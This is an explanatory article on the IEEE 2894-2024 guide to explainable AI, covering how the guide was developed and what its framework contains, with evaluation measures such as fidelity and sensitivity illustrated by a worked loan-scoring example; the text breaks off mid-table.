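# IEEE 2894: the guide to an architectural framework for explainable artificial intelligence

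## What is IEEE 2894, and who wrote it?

IEEE 2894-2024, the *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is a voluntary technical document about making the results of AI systems understandable to people. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also issues technical standards, published it on 30 August 2024. The guide is 55 pages long and is listed at 83 dollars (IEEE, 2024). The association's standards arm, IEEE SA (2024), describes it as a "technological blueprint" for building, deploying and managing machine-learning models. The project began in 2020, led by WeBank, a Chinese digital bank.

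### Results without reasons

A machine-learning model computes an output from its inputs using numbers adjusted during training, often millions of them or more. In most large models, no single number corresponds to a reason a person could state. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with such a model, and the model gives a low score to a woman with a steady job and no missed payments. The loan officer can see the score but can't tell her what to change, and the bank's auditors can't easily tell whether her postcode counted against her. People in the field call such a model a black box, and explainable AI (XAI) is the collection of methods for making its results understandable.

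The right explanation depends on who needs it, because the officer, the auditor and the applicant have different questions. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists data scientists, business owners, regulators, end-users, verification and insurance bodies, and advocacy groups among those with a stake in explanations.

The bank could avoid much of the difficulty by using a model that people can read from the start, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt. An explanation that comes from the model itself is called ante-hoc. Using such a model can reduce accuracy on complicated data, though researchers disagree about how much. The bank could instead keep its opaque model and produce a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after training.

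Two common post-hoc methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the woman's application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to her real application. The formula approximates the model for applications close to hers. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose the model's average approval score is 60, knowing only her income brings it to 50, knowing only her debt brings it to 40, and knowing both brings it to 20. Income lowers the score by 10 if it comes first and by 20 if it comes after debt, so its share is the average, −15. The same calculation for debt gives −25, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 40. An explanation that gives a number for each input's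 contribution is called a feature attribution.

LIME and SHAP both make assumptions that can fail. According to *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, LIME assumes that the model behaves roughly linearly near the case being explained, and its explanations can differ between similar cases. SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, which income and debt usually aren't. A post-hoc explanation is itself a model of the original model, so it can be wrong even when the original prediction is right.

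The loan example calls for a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which inputs matter most across all applicants. The two are easy to confuse, but postcode might rank near the bottom overall and still have changed the outcome of this woman's application.

### What an IEEE guide is

IEEE issues three main kinds of document. A standard sets mandatory requirements, using the verb "shall". A recommended practice presents the procedures that IEEE prefers, using "should". A guide suggests approaches to good practice without firmly recommending any of them, using "may". IEEE 2894 is a guide, so a company can use all or part of it, and it has no criteria for conformance. P2976, a separate IEEE project, would set such criteria. IEEE SA's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence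 Systems* (2025) describes mandatory requirements that a system has to satisfy to be recognized as explainable.

IEEE uses the word "standard" loosely. IEEE SA (2024) announced the approval of 2894 under the heading "New Standards", alongside actual standards and recommended practices. Press reports that call the guide a standard follow IEEE's own usage, but they could mislead readers into thinking it is binding.

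All three kinds of document take the same route to approval. It starts with a project authorization request (PAR), the form by which IEEE approves a new project or a change to an existing one. The PAR for P2976, IEEE SA's *Standard for XAI* (2021), for example, lists the title, the working group and its chair, the responsible committee, the type of ballot and the expected date of the first vote. A standards committee supervises the work. IEEE's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development* (2024), written for a committee in the petroleum and chemical industry from a common IEEE template, makes such committees responsible for how a standard originates and evolves.

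The working group writes drafts until it thinks one is ready, and the committee then decides whether to send that draft to a ballot. For example, minutes from February 2025 show that four members of a sister committee voted to forward the first draft of a standard for testing a "Trusted Data Matrix System", with no opposition or discussion (IEEE SA, 2025). A larger group votes in the ballot. At least three quarters of them must return a ballot, and at least three quarters of those voting yes or no must vote yes. The Standards Review Committee (RevCom) then reviews the file, and its members must agree that the project met the procedural requirements, as IEEE SA's *Standards Review Committee (RevCom)* explains. RevCom makes a recommendation, the Standards Board decides, and editors prepare the approved text for publication.

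### From June 2020 to August 2024

P2894 (the P marks a document still in development) first appears in the Standards Board's approvals of 3 June 2020. IEEE SA (2020) listed it as a new project authorization request under C/LT, the code for the IEEE Computer Society's Learning Technology committee (IEEE SA, 2023). The committee was an odd choice, since its other new project that day dealt with security and privacy in virtual classrooms. IEEE SA (2020) gives no reason for the assignment.

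*Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved* (Cheng, 2020), published in China Daily on 29 July, reported that IEEE had "recently" approved the project and that WeBank had organised the first working group meeting the previous Friday, 24 July. IEEE had approved it in June.

IEEE's page for the guide gives the date of PAR approval as 29 June 2023, almost three years after the first meeting. The Standards Board was changing an existing project that day, since IEEE SA (2023) listed P2894 under "Modified PARs" in the board's approvals. The page evidently shows the date of the latest PAR instead of the original one. The same thing happened to P2976, whose PAR dates from 2021. IEEE's New Standards Committee recommended a modified PAR for it in October 2025, according to IEEE SA (2025), and the project's page now gives 4 November 2025 as the approval date.

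The contents of the 2023 modification are less certain. The code next to P2894 had become C/AISC, for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, so the project had moved to that committee at some point in the three years. Draft 9, dated 1 August 2023, also had a rewritten scope and purpose. The modified PAR probably included these changes too, since a PAR fixes a project's scope, but the board's list gives only the project's number, committee and title.

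Draft 9, which ran to 51 pages, went to the board. RevCom considered it at its teleconference on 29 January 2024. The submission deadline for that meeting was 19 December (IEEE SA, 2023), so the ballot had presumably closed by then. RevCom recommended approval by seven votes to two, with one abstention. IEEE SA (2024) listed 25 drafts in that round, and P2894 was the only one to receive a vote against. The two members who opposed it, Edward Addy and Jon Rosdahl, gave no reasons in the published recommendations. RevCom checks procedure, so their votes are weak evidence about the quality of the text. The two members might have objected to something about the ballot or the handling of comments.

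The Standards Board approved the guide on 15 February 2024, three years and eight months after the first PAR. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering*, a 2026 paper, puts the usual interval at two to three years.

The approved draft was on sale in May 2024, before the final edition came out. The retail entry for IEEE (2024), dated 15 May, lists the draft at 51 pages and offers Draft 9 in both an "unapproved" and an "approved" version, so approval seems not to have changed the text. The finished guide was published on 30 August and is four pages longer. The Swedish standards institute's entry for IEEE (2024) mistakenly gives that date as the date of approval.

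IEEE removes a document from active status if nobody revises it within ten years, so the deadline for this guide is 2034. IEEE SA's *Amendments, corrigenda, and errata*, a chapter of the style manual, says that even an amendment needs its own project authorization request (PAR) and ballot. IEEE's page shows no active project for the working group.

### The participants

The working group elected Lixin Fan, a principal scientist in WeBank's AI department, as its chair. IEEE still names Fan in that role. The vice-chair was Chen Yixing, chief data officer at the fund manager China Asset Management. Cheng counted 21 institutions and companies at the first meeting, from technology, finance, retailing and smart-city work, and named six besides WeBank:

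- China Asset Management
- the online retailer JD
- Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat
- the telecoms and electronics maker Huawei
- Squirrel AI, an education company
- Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm

In the same report Cheng called the project the world's first industry standard specifically to solve the black box problem in AI applications. This claim deserves some scepticism, because in July 2020 the project had been authorised and had held one meeting but had no text, and the document was always going to be a guide. WeBank's *Leading Development of New International Standard* (2024), a press release about an IEEE guide to blockchain-based data transfer, made a similar claim when that project was authorised, calling it the first international standard for trusted personal data portability. In these announcements, "first" seems to mean the first to get a project approved.

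All seven known organisations develop AI, use it in their business or invest in it. None is a regulator, consumer group, hospital or university. Finance, one of the two example fields in the guide's published scope, is well represented, with a bank and a fund manager in the two leading posts. The other field is healthcare, in which no known participant has obvious expertise. Readers have reason to expect the guide to reflect what large companies find practicable, and to check carefully how it treats people affected by a decision.

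But this is weak evidence. Fourteen or fifteen of the 21 participants are unnamed, depending on whether Cheng counted WeBank among them, and any of those could have been a university or a public body. Attending the first meeting also doesn't mean a participant helped draft the guide. More than three years passed before the board approved it, and working groups often gain and lose members. The voters are a separate body, and IEEE's rules require a balance of interests among them. IEEE normally lists working group members and voters in a document's front matter, but 2894's front matter is sold with the rest of the text, and the public catalogue entries omit the names.

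The sponsoring committee's membership is public, but it doesn't show who wrote or voted on this guide, because the available roster is from mid-2026, two years after publication, and the committee supervises dozens of projects. IEEE's roster for the committee, the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, includes members from Alibaba, Lenovo, NVIDIA, Lockheed Martin, the City of Toronto, a European non-profit law centre and many universities. This is a much broader group than the one that met in July 2020. Huawei is the only company from Cheng's list on the roster, and WeBank is not on it.

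### What changed in the scope and purpose

IEEE changed its description of the guide while the group was working. The earlier version, marked copyright 2022, is still listed in the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue, under IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In that version, the guide "specifies an architectural framework" to help people adopt explainable AI (XAI), and covers its definition, the categories of techniques, the situations that call for them, and the evaluation of XAI in real applications. The purpose was to help developers explain machine learning to regulators, end-users and people who make decisions, as well as to each other, while still complying with regulations and with any requirements on fairness, accountability, safety and privacy.

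Most of that had gone by August 2023. IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is Draft 9, "provides a technological framework" and aims to increase the trustworthiness of AI systems. The scope now covers requirements for human-understandable explanations in different uses, tools for producing them, and "measurable solutions" for evaluation. The published scope and purpose, as the retailer's entry for IEEE (2024) reproduces them, differ from Draft 9 only in copy-editing ("e.g." became "for example", and "great values" became "great value").

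In the final statement of purpose, IEEE replaced its list of readers, which had included regulators and end-users, with "all stakeholders". It also replaced the clause about meeting regulatory requirements with a reference to human ethics principles. The drafters may simply have preferred general language, but the final version gives a compliance officer much less reason than the earlier one to think the guide would help with legal duties.

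The change to evaluation is harder to interpret. The 2022 wording was about evaluating XAI, which most naturally means testing whether the explanations are good. An undated version in a European catalogue, IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, looks like an intermediate version. It already has the aim of trustworthiness but would still evaluate "XAI systems", for accuracy, privacy and security. The final scope calls for evaluating the AI system instead, and adds availability, resiliency and safety to the list of qualities. A system can do well on all six and still give useless explanations. Perhaps the intention was to measure how adding explanations affects a system's performance, but the sentence ends with "under such status", and it isn't clear what status that is.

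IEEE's abstract for the guide is out of date. It still lists the definition of XAI, the types of methods and the situations that suit each, and the evaluation of XAI, which is roughly the 2022 outline.

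## How does the framework decide what to explain, how, and to whom?

The guide leaves these decisions to the people who build and use a system, but lists three aspects of explainability for them to settle: content type (what to explain), communication (how to explain it) and stakeholders (to whom). *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports this list from page 14 of the guide. The paper compares its own planning template for AI projects with the guide and gives the most detailed public account of the guide's contents.

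The labels "content" and "communication" don't make clear which decisions belong under each. When Elia and colleagues matched the guide to their template, they put only the purpose of an explanation under content, such as validating the model or telling someone about a decision. Under communication they put the form of the result (text, a picture, statistics), whether it covers one decision or the whole model, whether the method works on any kind of model, and whether the explanation is ante-hoc or post-hoc. The guide may divide the two differently. If their matching is right, communication includes the choice of method, so a company that assigned it to its design team would also be giving that team most of the technical decisions.

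In practice, stakeholders usually have to be considered first, although they come last in the list. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of about 400 publications, that the audience determines both which details belong in an explanation and whether it is clear.

It isn't known how far the guide helps a reader choose a method for a given stakeholder. According to IEEE SA's abstract, the guide covers types of method and the scenarios that suit each. Elia and colleagues suggest using the guide to choose among methods, but neither they nor the abstract describe a rule for doing so.

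### A refused loan

This example uses made-up numbers and does not come from the guide. A bank's model gives applicants an average score of 60, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 58. The model adds 2 points for every 10,000 of yearly income, subtracts 3 for each missed payment and adds 1 for each year in the current job. An applicant earns 30,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for four years.

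To find what each input contributed, take the difference between her value and the average value, and multiply it by the points per unit:

| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 40,000 | +2 per 10,000 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −3 each | −3 × (2 − 0.5) = −4.5 |
| Years in job | 4 | 3 | +1 each | 1 × (4 − 3) = +1 |

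The contributions, which together form a feature attribution, add up to −5.5, so she scores 54.5 and the bank refuses the loan. Because the model only adds points, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and SHAP would give the same three numbers under its usual assumption that inputs are independent.

The model's developer, the bank and the applicant can all start from this table, but each needs something different from it. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), developers want explanations mainly for quality assurance, which means testing, debugging and making the system more robust. For that, the developer needs the points, averages and contributions for many applicants. Suppose one branch had entered monthly income instead of yearly. The applicant's income of 30,000 would appear as 2,500, and it would contribute −7.5 instead of −2. Similar numbers for many applicants from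 that branch would point to the error.

The bank has to defend the decision and sometimes correct it. It helps a loan officer to know that the result depends on the payment record. If one of the two missed payments turned out to be a clerical error, the score would be 57.5 and the bank would still refuse, but if both were errors, the score would be 60.5 and the applicant would get the loan. So the officer should check both before sending the letter. The bank also needs to keep the calculation in case an auditor asks about it.

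The applicant needs a reason in plain words and some idea of what would change the outcome. "You missed two payments; with none, you would have been approved" gives her most of this. Sending her the figure of −4.5 could mislead her, because it is relative to an average applicant who has missed half a payment. A clean record would have gained her 6 points. If the pass mark had been 60, she could have added 4.5 to her score of 54.5, got 59, and wrongly concluded that the missed payments made no difference to the decision.

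She also can't undo the missed payments. She would have to earn 17,500 more a year or stay in her job another three and a half years to gain the 3.5 points she lacks. Both figures can be calculated from the model, but neither is in the table.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view of audiences. Its *What goes into an explanation?* identifies six types of explanation, which an organisation can combine to suit the decision and the audience. The ICO accepts that the person affected may not need all six. Where a human makes the final decision, it also wants organisations to consider explaining how the system's recommendation informed that decision. For example, if the loan officer could have overruled the score, the applicant's letter should probably mention that.

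### The definition and the roles

IEEE SA's abstract describes explainable AI as research into making AI output easier for people to understand. This defines a field of research and gives no way to tell whether a particular system is explainable.

The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), treats explainability as a property of a system. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind a decision, prediction or recommendation in a way humans can understand. The same definition appears in a companion document, ISO/IEC 5339, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024).

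Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also include the audience in their definition. They say an explainable AI produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. The loan table probably qualifies under the ISO/IEC definition, since some humans can understand it. Whether it meets the Barredo Arrieta definition depends on the reader. It does for the developer and perhaps the officer, but for the applicant only if she can follow it. IEEE's abstract doesn't mention an audience, but the guide's third aspect introduces one.

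Elia and colleagues mention three roles in the guide: the developer, the customer and the subject. They quote a definition only for AI subjects, "organizations or entities who are impacted by the AI products or services" (p. 21), which includes the applicant.

These roles very probably come from ISO/IEC 22989. It has six main roles (provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authorities), and the clause list from Standards Australia (2023) shows the developer as a kind of producer. Two committees are unlikely to have arrived separately at a phrase as unusual as "AI subject". The guide's definition of a subject is also worded like the definitions in ISO/IEC 5339, which takes its role names from ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC 5339 defines a customer as an "organization or entity that uses an AI product or service", and a developer as an organization or entity concerned with developing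 such products and services.

The dates are also consistent with borrowing. ISO/IEC 22989 came out in July 2022. IEEE's 2022 purpose statement still had an older, looser list of readers, which the drafters had dropped by August 2023. Borrowing from the ISO/IEC vocabulary is common. For example, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks.

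The match may be incomplete, because the ISO/IEC vocabulary includes users, auditors and regulators, and Elia and colleagues mention none of them among the guide's roles. This could matter for the loan officer. In ISO/IEC 5339, the bank is the customer and the officer is a user in the customer's organisation. The officer has to deal with the applicant, often without statistical training, and so needs a different explanation than the bank's risk department does, a difference that a framework with only a "customer" could easily miss.

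Separating the customer from the subject is still an improvement on some earlier schemes. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* groups the people who operate a system, those who carry out its decisions and those subject to them into a single community of users. In the loan example, that would put the officer and the applicant together.

One organisation can also hold two roles. A bank that trains its own model is both developer and customer, and ISO/IEC 5339 explicitly allows the customer to be another department of the same company. The bank then produces the explanation and is also one of the two parties meant to assess it, so the applicant is the only outside assessor. WeBank has its own AI department, so the drafters would have known this situation well.

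### Before, during and after modeling

The guide divides the work into three stages: pre-modeling, modeling and post-modeling (p. 20, as cited by Elia and colleagues). IEEE SA's abstract lists three dangers of losing explainability: "vicious data", poor design of a model's structure, and suspicion among stakeholders and the public. These dangers correspond fairly well to the three stages, although the abstract doesn't make the connection.

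In pre-modeling, before there is a model to explain, the developer assesses the data's quality and how it will affect later explanations. For example, suppose the bank had stored blank payment histories as zero missed payments, and the true average was 1 instead of 0.5. If the model's points stay the same, correcting the average leaves the applicant's score at 54.5, but it lowers the average score from 60 to 58.5 and shrinks the contribution of her missed payments from −4.5 to −3. Her score was correct, but the explanation overstated how much her missed payments lowered it relative to the average.

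The data-centric methods in the guide seem to belong mostly to this stage. Elia and colleagues describe them as ways to improve the quality of training data so that the model performs better. A developer might count missing values, look for groups with few examples, or check whether two columns record the same thing. Calling this explanation is a bit of a stretch, since cleaning the data doesn't show the applicant why the bank refused her. But the developer can learn from these checks why a model does badly for some group, and sometimes that is worth passing on. Elia and colleagues give the example of a medical system trained mainly on men, which could warn the physician when the patient is a woman. Writing that warning requires knowing what was in the training data, but not looking inside the model.

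During modeling, the developer decides whether to develop the explanation along with the model. This ante-hoc approach produces a model that people can understand directly, such as the loan model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide such transparent models into simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent ones. According to Elia and colleagues, the guide uses the same three ideas on pages 23 and 24. The loan model does well on all three because the officer can redo the whole calculation by hand, each part has a meaning, and it is clear how any combination of inputs leads to a score.

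An ante-hoc model can be more complex than this. Elia and colleagues point to neural networks with a prototype layer, which store representative examples, measure how closely a new input resembles each one, and base their output on those resemblances. A bank using such a network could tell an applicant that her case most resembled a type of past application that ended in default. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and that part can be as hard to interpret as any other neural network, so the applicant might still not know why the cases counted as similar.

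Post-modeling begins after the model is trained. The developer produces a post-hoc explanation, and the customer and the subject assess it. This is the first stage where Elia and colleagues report anyone other than the developer taking part.

That looks late, because by then the developer has already chosen between a readable model and an opaque one, which is probably the choice that matters most to the bank and the applicant. Under ISO/IEC 5339, by contrast, producers often consult customers at the start to determine requirements, and customers keep a role throughout the system's life. The IEEE guide may provide for early consultation in a part that Elia and colleagues don't discuss. Either way, the guide is voluntary, so before anyone trains a model, a bank could ask its officers and some past applicants what they need to know.

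The applicant, as the subject, can judge whether she understands the letter and whether it helps her, but not its fidelity, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model did, because she sees neither the model nor other people's results. She could easily approve an explanation that is clear but wrong.

Readable models need this assessment too. Elia and colleagues note that intrinsically explainable models can also be evaluated for usability or quality, which is partly why their template handles ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations together. The loan table, for example, comes from a fully readable model but could still have misled the applicant about her missed payments.

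The three stages centre on training a model, which is only part of a system's life. The life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 has eight stages, from inception through deployment, monitoring and re-evaluation to retirement. If the bank retrains its model every year, both the points and the averages change, and an explanation that was correct in January could be wrong by the following January. Perhaps users are meant to repeat the three stages after each retraining, which would solve most of the problem.

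### Methods that look inside the model

LIME and SHAP, in their general forms, need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Model-specific methods also use knowledge of how a particular kind of model works. Elia and colleagues say the guide covers these methods comprehensively, and they give gradient-based methods for deep neural networks as an example.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In the loan model, the gradients are the points: +2 per 10,000 of income, −3 per missed payment and +1 per year in the job. They are the same for every applicant. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average gives the contributions in the table.

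In a neural network, the gradient differs from one applicant to the next, so the computer must calculate it for each one. It starts at the output and moves back through the layers, multiplying at each step by how strongly that layer's output responds to its input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's numbers, so it is fast and every developer already has the software. For an image, the result is one value per pixel, which a program can display as a heatmap. A physician can then see which parts of a scan most affected a suggested diagnosis.

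Gradients describe only small changes, so they can mislead. A loan model might take off 3 points for each of the first two missed payments and nothing for any after that. For an applicant who has missed five, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so the gradient for missed payments is zero, even though a clean record would raise the score by 6 points. A common remedy, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference case, such as an applicant with no missed payments, to the actual case. The average reflects the drop over the first two missed payments, but it depends on which reference case the developer picks.

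The choice between the two kinds of method also affects who can produce the explanation. Calculating gradients requires access to the inside of the model. If the bank buys its scores from an outside company and sees only the numbers, it has to rely on the supplier for gradient-based explanations. It could still run LIME or SHAP itself by submitting altered applications and recording the scores. The guide reportedly gives the developer the job of producing explanations, which suits methods that need inside access, but a bank that distrusts its supplier might also want to produce its own.

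### What "architecture" means here

Software engineers usually use "architecture" to mean components and the connections between them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes an architecture of this kind for robots in places such as nuclear sites. The system's information passes through a "Central Executive" with two parts: an agent that chooses actions based on its beliefs, desires and intentions, and an explainer that accounts for past and future actions. The design has not been implemented yet, but a programmer could start from it.

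Neither IEEE's published scope for IEEE 2894 nor the account by Elia and colleagues specifies a software component, an interface between components or a format for storing an explanation.

The guide is an architecture in the looser sense that it organises choices and the people who make them. Engineers sometimes use "architecture framework" for a scheme that sorts stakeholders and their concerns, so the title is defensible. The robot proposal has almost the opposite gap, since it specifies components but leaves for future work the question of what explanations particular stakeholders need.

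A bank that followed the guide would know to ask what its officers and applicants need, and would know at what stage to choose an explanation method. Its engineers would still have to decide where the explanation software runs, what it records and how the result reaches the officer's screen, so two banks could both follow the guide and build systems that can't exchange explanations.

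## How does the guide say explanations should be tested?

IEEE promises "measurable solutions to evaluate AI systems in terms of explainability" in the guide's published scope. According to Elia and colleagues, the guide lists qualitative, quantitative, subjective and objective measures, includes fidelity and sensitivity among the properties to test, and adds three criteria for the model's own transparency. They don't report a formula or a pass mark from the guide, so a company that wants a yes-or-no answer would probably have to supply both.

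### Four kinds of measure

Elia and colleagues group the four kinds of measures in two incompatible ways. Citing page 23 of the guide, they first connect qualitative and quantitative measures with users' experience, and subjective and objective measures with the mathematical quality of an explanation. Later they connect subjective measures with usability and objective measures with quality.

The second grouping is very probably the guide's. It fits the rest of their paper, where subjective evaluation relies on surveys, case studies and focus groups, and objective evaluation relies on calculation. It also fits the guide's likely source, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which classes fidelity and sensitivity as quantitative, objective measures, and displays of examples and ratings of user satisfaction as subjective ones. The guide describes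 sensitivity as how far an explanation is "affected by the small disturbance from the test point" (p. 12), and the 2019 paper has "affected by insignificant perturbations from the test point". If the drafters borrowed this definition, they probably borrowed the grouping too, though only the guide's own text could settle this.

The two pairs still make different distinctions. If ten loan officers rate a refusal letter out of five, their average rating is a number, but it measures their opinions.

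### What users can judge

In user assessment, people say whether an explanation meets their needs. Elia and colleagues report that the guide also has users assess regulatory compliance, based on what they know of their rights (p. 25), but they don't explain how this would work.

US credit law gives an idea of how far a user could test an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

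An applicant who knows these rules can complain if her letter gives no reasons. But a lender that refused her for an illegal reason could give a legal one instead, and she couldn't tell. People who don't know their rights won't even notice that reasons are missing. So user assessment can reveal some breaches, but somebody with access to the model has to check for the rest.

### Fidelity

To test an explanation's fidelity, or its accuracy about the model, change the input, use the explanation to predict how the output will change, and compare that with what happens. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the opposite quantity, infidelity:

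infidelity = average of (I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here x is the application, f(x) is its score, I is the change to the inputs, and Φ is the explanation, with one weight per input. I · Φ is the predicted difference in score, calculated by multiplying each change by its weight and adding up the results. The square brackets contain the actual difference. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

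The refused applicant scored 54.5, against a pass mark of 58. Replacing her two missed payments with the average of 0.5 makes I equal to 1.5. The weight is −3 per missed payment, so the explanation predicts that her original score minus the new one will be −4.5. The new score is 59, so the prediction is exactly right, and she would pass. Replacing her income with the average raises her score only to 56.5, which is still a refusal, confirming that missed payments mattered more than income.

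The loan model was bound to do well on this test because the explanation uses the model's own weights. The test is more useful for explanations such as a LIME explanation of a neural network, where nobody knows beforehand whether the weights are right.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues use the worst case:

sensitivity = largest ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ for all y within distance r of x

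The double bars stand for the distance between two explanations, and whoever runs the test chooses r, the size of a "slight" change.

Suppose the applicant's income goes up by 1,000, and the bank is comparing two explainers, A and B, which agreed about her original application:

| | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, A and B | −2 | −4.5 | +1 | −5.5 |
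| After the change, A | −1.8 | −4.5 | +1 | −5.3 |
| After the change, B | −4.6 | −1.7 | +1 | −5.3 |

Her new score is 54.7, which is 5.3 below the average of 60, and both explanations correctly add up to that difference. But A's explanation changed by 0.2 and B's by about 3.8. With B, a trivial raise would change the main reason in her letter from missed payments to income.

A fidelity test can also catch B, depending on which inputs the tester replaces. Replacing only the missed payments changes the score by 4.5, but B's explanation predicts a change of 1.7. The error is 2.8, or 7.84 when squared, and replacing only the income gives the same error. If the tester replaces all three inputs at once, B's errors cancel and its infidelity is zero. A fidelity result therefore doesn't mean much unless the tester also reports which inputs they replaced.

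Low sensitivity isn't enough either because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a constant explanation has the lowest sensitivity possible. An explainer that printed −2, −4.5 and +1 for everybody would have a sensitivity of zero, but it would attribute a 4.5-point loss to missed payments even for people with perfect payment records. Some models' outputs also change sharply with a small change in input. If a bank took off 5 points for any income under 30,500, a faithful explanation would have to change a lot between incomes of 30,000 and 31,000.

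The two goals can often be met together. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over inputs close to the original, which lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases. Too much averaging, however, would lead back to the constant explanation.

### Transparency of the model

The three transparency criteria apply to the model, whatever explanation comes with it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

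- **Simulatability:** a person can look over the whole model and calculate its output for a given input.
- **Decomposability:** a person can analyse each component, such as an input or a weight, separately.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** the mathematical process from input to output is open to inspection.

With small changes, the loan model would no longer meet all three. With 300 inputs instead of three, each weight would still have a meaning, but no officer could work through the whole model in a reasonable time. If one input were a "risk index" from a company that keeps its formula secret, the model would no longer be decomposable, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require every input to be readily interpretable.

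The guide may use some of these words differently. Elia and colleagues describe its simulatability as examining how the model's behaviour changes as the data varies (p. 23), which sounds closer to a sensitivity test. Either the guide or their summary uses the term loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) applied "algorithmic transparency" to the training algorithm, while the guide reportedly applies it to how combinations of inputs produce outputs (p. 24). On a literal reading of the guide's version, a huge neural network could qualify if its owner published all the weights, because anyone could then follow the arithmetic, although this wouldn't help a loan officer.

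There is no agreed way to measure these properties. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and the share of correct answers served as the measure of simulatability. For decomposability, the survey asked how the formula behaved when one variable moved within a range. A bank could copy this cheaply. It could give ten officers the points and an applicant's file and ask for the score, then ask what happens as missed payments go from zero to three. (The score falls by 9.)

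### A score that combines two tests

Elia and colleagues describe one way to combine such criteria into a single number for explanations made with LIME or SHAP. Their fidelity-robustness score comes from earlier work by two of the paper's co-authors. Neither the score nor the rule of thumb that goes with it is part of the IEEE guide.

The first half of the score is a pair of randomisation checks. The developer trains a second model on data with scrambled answers, so that "repaid" and "defaulted" no longer match the right applicants, and explains that model too. The developer also explains a model whose internal numbers are random. If the new explanations look like the originals, the originals can't reveal much about the real model. The result is 0 for failure or 1 for success.

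The second half measures robustness. The developer trains and tests the model on slightly different splits of the data, then compares how the explanations rank the inputs, using a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top-ranked inputs. The final score is the product of the two halves, so an explanation that fails the randomisation checks gets 0 however stable it is. Elia and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.8 is good and above 0.9 is pretty good. Below that, they advise generating new explanations, perhaps with a different model, dataset or method.

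The 0.8 threshold looks too low for a case like the loan. The ranking measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which in its common form divides each input's importance by a number that grows with its position in the list. The correct order for the applicant is missed payments (4.5), income (2) and years in job (1), which gives 4.5 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 6.26. Swapping the first two gives 2 + 4.5/1.58 + 1/2 = 5.34. The score is then 5.34/6.26 = 0.85, so two explanations that disagree about the main reason for the refusal could still count as good. Reversing the order completely would still give 0.72.

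The randomisation checks are also fairly weak, since they show that an explanation depends on the model but not that it describes the model correctly. Elia and colleagues treat robustness as a way to calculate the guide's sensitivity, but the robustness score comes from varying the data split instead of the individual application, so it might never detect explainer B.

### Do these measures identify faithful explanations?

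Tests that remove inputs can give misleading results. A scan with its most important region blacked out is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the region mattered. *F-Fidelity*, a 2025 paper, describes this in its abstract as a flaw in the most widely used approach to evaluation.

Zheng and Shirani (2025), in *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, tested metrics for evaluating explanations. They degraded explanations with increasing amounts of random noise and checked whether each metric ranked them in the right order. Their own metric did this more consistently than the existing ones where strange inputs were a problem, and about as well elsewhere. They also report statistics over 500 images. The results are good evidence that a metric can detect a damaged explanation, but a noise experiment doesn't test the harder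 task of choosing between two reasonable explanations that disagree.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), an audit of SHAP and LIME, shows how much an explanation's fidelity can depend on the model. It measured fidelity after removing 3 to 82 of the top-ranked inputs. The random forest and XGBoost models both combine many decision trees.

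| Model and explainer | 3 removed | 10 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.757 |
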